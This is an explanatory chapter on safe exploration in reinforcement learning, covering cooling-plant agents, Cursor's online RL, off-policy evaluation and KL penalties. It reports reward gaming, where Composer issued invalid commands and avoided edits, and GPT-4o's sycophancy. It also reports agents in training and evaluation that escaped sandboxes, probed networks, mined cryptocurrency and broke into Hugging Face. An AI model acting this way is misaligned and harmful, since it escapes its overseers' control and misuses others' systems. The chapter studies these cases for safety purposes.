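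To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old rules for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. It met the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Its advantage was smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already running near capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

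### What went wrong in the buildings

At first, the model's predictions often didn't depend on the agent's actions. The old rules rarely changed some settings, so a model trained on data collected under those rules could predict energy use well from the other measurements alone. Its average error was low, but it couldn't predict what would happen if a pump ran faster. A filter based on such predictions also can't separate settings that break a limit from settings that don't.

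Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. For example, switching off a chiller at low demand should save energy. Limiting the inputs to the most relevant measurements helped, but the model still missed some effects. They then discarded the old controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous as the agent's, and trained only on data from the agent's own control. The old controller had provided a safe starting point, but its records had too little variety to learn from.

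The limits also caused problems. Building managers can usually recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in a form a program could apply. Some limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Others ruled out settings that the old controller used routinely. The researchers worked through these cases with Trane and relaxed some of the limits.

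Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check the 45 °F limit. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F above the limit until the agent adapted.

The agent predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours. If the agent had turned one off just before demand rose, the harm could have appeared long after those 15 minutes. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers to run and left the agent to choose the other settings.

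### Why code suggestions need fresh data

Cursor, a code editor, uses a model called Tab to suggest a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and possible follow-up suggestions.

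Cursor trains the model with a *policy gradient*, which changes the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. If J is the policy's average reward and θ stands for the model's parameters, the direction that raises J fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) × R(s,a)]

where π(a|s, θ) is the probability of suggestion a in situation s, and R is its reward. Each suggestion in the data pushes up its own probability in proportion to its reward. The average has to run over suggestions from the model that Cursor is updating, because otherwise some suggestions get more pushes than they should.

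Suppose the current model chooses equally often between suggestion A, which programmers accept 75% of the time, and suggestion B, which they accept 65% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. The total push towards each suggestion is its share of the data times its average reward. With fresh data, A gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so A becomes more likely. If the data come from an older version that chose A only 20% of the time, A gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and B gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the update favours B even though A is better.

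Cursor therefore sends new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code worked.

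*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. After automated tests for regressions, Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two unwanted habits from the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, so the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the agent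 was making fewer edits.

### How much exploration each system can afford

A bad cooling command takes effect without anyone reviewing it, and the next command has to start from the resulting temperature. Some effects last for hours. A bad code suggestion usually distracts a programmer for a moment and leaves the code unchanged. The formula for Tab's policy gradient assumes that the model's suggestions don't affect which situations it is given next, which is only approximately true because accepted suggestions change the code.

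The number of trials differs even more. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so trying something unusual on 0.1% of them would give over 400,000 trials a day. A building controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it explores on 5% of them, it makes about 14 exploratory choices a day and would need about 76 years to reach 400,000. Cursor can therefore spread its exploration over many users, while a cooling agent has to choose each experiment carefully.

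Exploration in a code editor does little harm only if programmers notice the mistakes. If someone accepts a suggestion with a hidden security flaw, the model receives a reward of 0.75, the same as for correct code. Composer's mistakes can be more serious than Tab's because Composer, like other agents with tools, edits files and runs commands.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping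 sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI finished training the model before releasing it, using feedback from users as one of several rewards, so this wasn't live exploration. But the case shows that harm can spread over many conversations without any one of them reaching an obviously unsafe state. A cooling system can check every five minutes whether the water is above 45 °F, but no similar threshold marks the reply at which reassurance becomes harmful. A check on single replies could pass nearly all of them.

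OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model based on the users' response. A larger A/B test might not have helped, because it would have measured the same approval that training had rewarded, only more precisely. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

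### Estimating a new policy from old records

An A/B test exposes some people or equipment to the new policy. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by estimating how the new policy would perform from records of the old one. The basic method, *importance sampling*, weights the recorded returns in the same way as off-policy Monte Carlo learning on the cliff walk. With n records, where record i has a return of Gᵢ, the estimate is

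(1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ, with wᵢ = Π π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The sum runs over records and the product over the steps in each record. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out. The engineers still need to know, or estimate, how likely the old policy was to take each action.

In the earlier junction example, the robot went left on 90 of 100 trips, with a return of 5 each, and right on 10, with a return of 6 each. A new policy would go each way half the time. Each left trip therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each right trip a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate for the new policy is (90 × 0.56 × 5 + 10 × 5 × 6)/100 ≈ 5.5, which is correct if the returns never vary. The old policy averaged 5.1, so the new one looks better.

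However, the estimate depends heavily on ten trips. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposes releasing a new policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on its performance is at least as good as a chosen baseline. The user decides on the baseline and on the acceptable probability of error. For a large number of records, an approximate 95% lower bound is

estimate − 1.645 × s/√n

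where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns wᵢGᵢ. Here s is about 8.2, so the bound is about 4.2, well below 5.1, and the robot should keep its old policy for now. If the proportions stayed the same, it would need about 1,130 trips for the bound to pass 5.1.

That formula can be unreliable when a few records have very large weights. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an exact bound using only the range of the weighted returns. If they lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true value is above the estimate minus b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). In the example b is 30, so the 95% bound is only 1.8, and the robot would need about 8,400 trips. Thomas tested several bounds on simulated data with rare large values. An approximate method based on resampling was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. Two exact methods were never wrong in a million trials, because their bounds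 were lower than necessary.

In a simulated marketing task with 100,000 records, Thomas obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for a new policy's click rate. This was above the old policy's rate of 0.432%, so the new policy passed. Its true rate was about 0.496%. The method suits advertising because records are plentiful and a missed click does little damage.

These guarantees assume that the environment hasn't changed since the records were made. Thomas gives the examples of a robot wearing down and bacteria becoming resistant to a drug. Drifting sensors in a cooling plant would also break this assumption. As with "safe policy improvement" in offline learning, a policy with a better average return may still cause serious harm.

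### Which estimator to believe

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, tested this kind of release rule while an agent was still learning from recorded data. After each round of training, they calculated a 95% lower bound using separate test records, and approved the policy only if the bound exceeded the old policy's average return. They compared three estimators on two simulated control tasks. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, failed to recognise better policies on either task. The other two, which used a learned model of the environment, did recognise them.

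The estimators ranked differently on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model-based estimator showed no improvement because the patients' condition was too hard to predict. The lower bound from weighted importance sampling stayed below the doctors' average. Only the third estimator, which combines both approaches, indicated that the new policy was better. Nobody could run the policy on real patients to check the estimates, so the decision to release it would have depended on the choice of estimator.

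Abdelwahed and colleagues also had too few hospital records to use fresh ones for each test. Repeated testing weakens a 95% guarantee. If 20 policies are all worse than the old one and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### When many records contain little information

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent, equally useful records that would carry as much information as the records collected. In live systems, it can be far smaller than the actual number of records, for two reasons.

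Importance sampling loses information as tasks get longer. Suppose the new policy always takes one action in each state, and the old policy takes that same action 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the old records match the new policy at every step. The rest have a weight of zero, so out of 1,000 records, about five count, each with a weight of 194. A single code suggestion has only one step, so 90% of the records would be useful. A day of cooling has 288 steps, and practically no records would match.

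Correlation between observations has a similar effect even when the policy doesn't change. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. But successive readings from a plant resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.9 and fades steadily with distance, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

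n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)

For 300 readings, this gives about 16 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 17%. These figures are rough because the approximation applies to averages and not strictly to rare failures. At one reading every five minutes, 300 readings cover 25 hours, so a record with no failures may reflect little more than one day's weather.

### Exploring with a baseline in reserve

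A trusted controller can also limit how much an agent loses while it explores. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require the agent's total expected return to stay above a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned:

J(π₁) + … + J(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) × k × J(π_b)

Here J is a policy's expected return, π₁ to πₖ are the policies used in the first k episodes, π_b is the baseline, and α is the share of return the designers are willing to lose. Before each episode, the agent picks a promising new policy using optimistic estimates. It then checks the condition using pessimistic estimates from importance sampling. If the condition fails, it runs the baseline for that episode.

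Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode, α is 0.1, and the agent has run the baseline 20 times. The next policy it would try might earn nothing. The pessimistic total after 21 episodes is 200, which is above the required 189, so the trial can go ahead. A second trial is also allowed, since 200 is above the required 198. A third would need 207, so the agent must first earn more by running the baseline.

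Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never breaks the condition, and that the performance lost by falling back on the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough for importance sampling to work. They acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't scale to large problems, and suggest combining the same check with other learning and evaluation methods.

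The condition limits the total loss but sets no separate limit on the loss in a single episode. A code editor can recover from two worthless sessions after 20 good ones, but if the chiller were wrecked, the baseline would have no working plant to run.

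## Language-model agents that acted outside their training environment

Developers usually train a coding agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment where it can edit files and run commands. Like a robot's simulator, the sandbox is meant to keep the agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. In at least two training runs, an agent got outside its sandbox.

### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, introduced ROME, an open-source language model that works on programming tasks by running commands and reading the results. While agents attempted its training tasks, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

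The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs, at no regular time. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions behind the traffic. In one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and it had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

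The team infers that these were "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while reinforcement learning optimised it. An instrumental action is a means to some other goal. The logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. "Side effects" is better supported than "instrumental", because it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent pass a programming test.

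The team's account of the incident gives no counts, so we can't tell whether the agent did this in one episode in a hundred or one in a million. The team also reports no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning. If the earlier model had made unauthorised connections just as often when given the same tasks and tools, the cause would be its previous training or the setup. The team doesn't mention an independent check of the logs either. An outside reviewer might have tested other explanations, for example that code supplied with a task had started some of the traffic.

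Afterwards, the team combined its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not reliably interpret or audit. It then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary programming tasks, and produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for use in later training. The account doesn't include the rate of unauthorised behaviour after this training.

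### A second training run, and what evaluations add

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. They found several, which OpenAI says it has since addressed. In November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The state alleges that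 the September run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, but no court has tested the claim.

IANS adds that the reward signal in the September run correctly penalised what the agent did. The penalty makes the agent less likely to do it again, but, as on the cliff walk, it comes only after the harmful action.

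The best-known incident of 2026 happened during an evaluation, not in training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, while being tested on their ability to find and exploit software flaws. An evaluation measures a model without updating it, so the agents weren't trying actions to learn from rewards. Their behaviour was also too consistent to be random noise. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days and believed the agent was looking for the benchmark's solutions. The breach is evidence of what a trained model may do when its isolation fails, not of the dangers of exploration noise.

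### Exploration by sampling

A gridworld agent explores by sometimes replacing its chosen move with a random one. A language-model agent can explore without this rule because its policy is already random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the agent draws one according to those probabilities. Running the same task eight times can therefore produce eight different plans.

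Learning from human code changes which mistakes an agent is likely to make. An agent that typed 30 characters at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard would have about a 1 in 10^59 chance of producing any particular 30-character command. A model that has learned from human code can write a working command on its first attempt, read the result, and write another that builds on it. Sampling from a capable model therefore produces by default the kind of coherent exploratory plan that Amodei and colleagues suspected was more dangerous than random moves.

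Designers also can't list every action open to a coding agent, as they can list every square and move in a gridworld. The agent acts through tool calls, and a single tool that runs commands allows more actions than anyone could list or check in advance. Rare actions also have many chances to occur. The ROME team trained its model on more than a million recorded attempts, although not all of them came from reinforcement learning. If an agent made an unauthorised connection in one attempt in 100,000, a million attempts would contain about ten such attempts.

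The end of an episode also provides less protection. On the cliff walk, a fall returns the agent to the start and leaves the environment unchanged. Resetting a sandbox restores its files, but it can't recall a message that has already reached another computer or recover the processing time used for mining. Training an agent in an environment with an open connection to the outside therefore has the effects of deploying it, even if its developers think of the environment as a simulator.

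A language model usually keeps exploring after training because developers still sample from it in use, whereas an engineer can set a gridworld agent's ε to zero. *Let It Flow* reports test results with sampling on and averages them over three runs because the outcomes vary. An action that the model rarely takes in training can therefore also occur, rarely, in normal use.

### Mostly on-policy, with little bootstrapping

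The contrast between SARSA and Q-learning only partly applies to language-model agents, many of which learn through policy gradients, as Cursor's Tab does. In *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so successful attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and failed ones get −0.25. GRPO needs no learned value estimate, so it doesn't bootstrap.

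ROME's algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method. It divides each attempt into chunks that typically end in a tool call, and gives each chunk the final reward, discounted by the number of chunks still to come. If the discount factor were 0.9 and the final reward 1, a chunk with four still to come would receive 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The data are slightly off-policy because the model keeps changing while earlier versions are still finishing their attempts. The team discards attempts that began under too old a version, and gives less weight to failed attempts that the current model would be less likely to make.

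Like SARSA, these methods learn from the actions the agent took, including unlucky ones. If one odd token leads to a failed test, the earlier choices in that attempt also become less likely. SARSA avoids the cliff because a fall lowers its return. ROME's agent, however, received a positive reward only when its work passed all of a task's tests, so an attempt that passed them and also mined cryptocurrency would have earned as much as one that only passed, unless something else in training penalised the mining.

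If one of the two successful attempts in the GRPO example included an unauthorised connection, every step in that attempt, including the connection, would get the same advantage of 0.75. Averaged over many groups, this doesn't favour a useless step, because attempts without it earn just as much. But the update from this one group would make the connection more likely because it happened to occur in a successful attempt, and no penalty would lower its probability again. Learning on-policy doesn't make the agent cautious about harm that its reward leaves out.

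The team also shortened the agent's search for successful attempts by starting some attempts partway through a successful example. On long tasks, success often depended on a few crucial decisions. If a task had ten such decisions and the agent got each right 70% of the time, only about 3% of full attempts would succeed. If it started after the eighth decision, 49% would. The team introduced the method to speed up learning, but an agent that needs fewer attempts to learn also has fewer opportunities to do harm.

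### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A developer may care less about a model's average attempt at a mathematics problem than about whether any of several attempts succeeds. *Pass@k* measures the latter as the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning often raises the success rate of single attempts while pass@k stalls or falls, because the model concentrates on a few similar solutions.

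They illustrate the problem with a choice among 100 actions. The best action has a reward of 1, but the policy starts concentrated on another peak, with a reward of 0.6. An ordinary policy gradient stayed at 0.6. They also prove that its updates can make the best action less likely. For example, suppose a policy takes actions worth 1, 0.6 and 0 with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. One update of size 1 raises the probability of the middle action so much that the best action's probability falls to 0.998%.

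Their method, RS-GRPO, makes the objective risk-seeking by using exponential utility with a positive β. In the experiment with 100 actions, policies with β of 4 or more found the best one. RS-GRPO changes only the advantage in GRPO, which becomes

(1/β) × (exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) over the group − 1)

where r is the attempt's reward. The table compares the two methods for a group of eight attempts, with β = 4:

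| Attempts that succeed | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | RS-GRPO: success | RS-GRPO: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 1.52 | −0.22 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

If we ignore signs and add up the advantages in each group, GRPO gives the hard and easy problems equal weight, while RS-GRPO gives the hard problem about six times as much. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks with five language models. It consistently improved pass@k, and the success rate of single attempts stayed the same or rose. They also prove that above some threshold, raising β slows the improvement of the best action. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends the method to diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in a hidden response. Its version adjusts the risk-sensitive advantage according to the state of the partly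 revealed text.

Wrong answers in these mathematics tests do no harm because they can be thrown away, but a tool call takes effect before anyone selects the best attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of doing harm, then across eight independent attempts there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds and a 34% chance that at least one does harm. Scoring only the best attempt can leave out the harm entirely.

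Adding a penalty to the reward may not solve this. Suppose success earns 1, harm earns −1, any other result earns 0, and no attempt both succeeds and does harm. The policy above has a mean reward of 0.05. A more careful policy that succeeds 8% of the time and never does harm has a mean of 0.08, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses it. But the best of eight attempts averages about 0.57 under the first policy and 0.49 under the careful one, so maximising the best-of-eight score favours the policy that does harm. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would hardly change the first policy's best-of-eight score, because the penalty would affect it only if all eight attempts did harm.

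Exponential utility produces the same reversal in a milder form. With the original penalty of 1, the agent prefers the careful policy when β is below about 0.92, but prefers the harmful one at β = 4. The formula also limits how strongly a single update can discourage an action. Because the exponential is always positive, no advantage can be lower than −1/β. At β = 4, the advantage of a harmful attempt therefore can't fall below −0.25, whether its reward is −1 or −1,000.

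Jiang and colleagues point out that some other methods that optimise pass@k can lose their training signal on easier tasks, once the success rate within a group of N attempts exceeds 1 − k/N. With 16 attempts and k = 8, a task on which 12 attempts succeed contributes nothing, because any eight of the 16 must include a success. If one of the four failures did harm, the model wouldn't learn from it.

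Risk-seeking training could still be safe if harm were counted separately from reward, as in constrained reinforcement learning, and if the limit on harm covered every attempt. Eight attempts with a 5% risk each would produce 0.4 harmful attempts on average, and a limit on only the selected attempt would miss most of them.

### Staying close to a base model

Another common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from a *base model*, which learned to predict human-written text and rarely does anything extreme. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

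KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum is over possible responses y, where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the base model. The divergence is large when the trained policy often does something that the base model almost never does. It is infinite if the trained policy sometimes does something that the base model never does.

If training subtracts a penalty of c per unit of divergence from the base model, the optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/c), where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the base model and R(y) is its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation. Suppose the base model takes a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, and the shortcut earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The trained policy takes the shortcut about 1.5% of the time at c =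 0.2 and 69% of the time at c = 0.1. Actions that have zero probability under the base model stay at zero, but a large enough reward can make a rare action common.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this weakness gets worse when the base model is only an imitation of the people its designers trust. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability because its data don't rule it out. The imitator can still have a very low error on the usual training measure. But an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator, taking the action 1% of the time, is at zero distance from the imitator and infinite distance from the people.

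Their argument has four steps:

- A careful imitator in a new situation can't be sure what people would do, so it has to give some probability to actions that they would never take.
- Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
- Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
- A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

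From this they prove a result for an idealised imitator that predicts using every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. The bound depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, not directly on how safely the people behaved. More training data help only very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

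The experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) in each conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silence counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. A language-model judge rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

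A divergence of ten nats from the base model is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They also warn developers not to use the average divergence per token to judge how close an agent is to the base model. Ten nats is about 0.04 per token over 256 tokens and 0.004 per token in a conversation ten times as long, although the agent's behaviour would have changed just as much.

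### How far the argument reaches

Cohen and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm, but they argue that the algorithm represents extremely careful reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful. However, a real network may be less open-minded than their imitator and give certain actions almost no probability, even without good evidence. The agent would then find those actions harder to exploit, but its designers could not rely on this.

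The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the high reward wasn't what made it simple, so the third step remains untested. Cohen and colleagues also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had earned much less reward, so the results describe agents that optimised successfully. The reward function also had an obvious flaw, since it rewarded silence. A developer could fix that flaw, although the unit tests in ROME's training were also an incomplete measure of what the developers wanted.

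A smaller KL budget would restrict the agent more. With 3 nats, training could make an action certain only if the base model already took it in at least about one in 20 attempts. But the divergence depends on how rare an action is, not on how harmful it is. If the base model finds the correct solution to a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, making that solution reliable takes about 6.9 nats, and so does making an equally rare unauthorised connection reliable. Any budget that allows the solution therefore also allows the connection, and only the reward or some other restriction can separate them. Jiang and colleagues treat the base model's habits as a trap that training has to escape, so their risk-seeking objective gives extra weight to rare actions with high rewards. These are the actions that concern Cohen and colleagues.

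Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three models give an outside connection probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, and give the next ordinary step 70%, 80% and 90%. The imitator gives the connection 0% and the ordinary step 70%, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains a correct model of the people, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people.

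Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of networks might approximate the set of models, but the researchers hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out a plausible model that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

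The agent would need help less often over time, since they cite a proof that the cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total. But a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The system that ran ROME's sandboxes can handle tens of thousands of environments at once. If 20,000 agents were working and 1% needed help at a given moment, 200 would be waiting for a person to answer.
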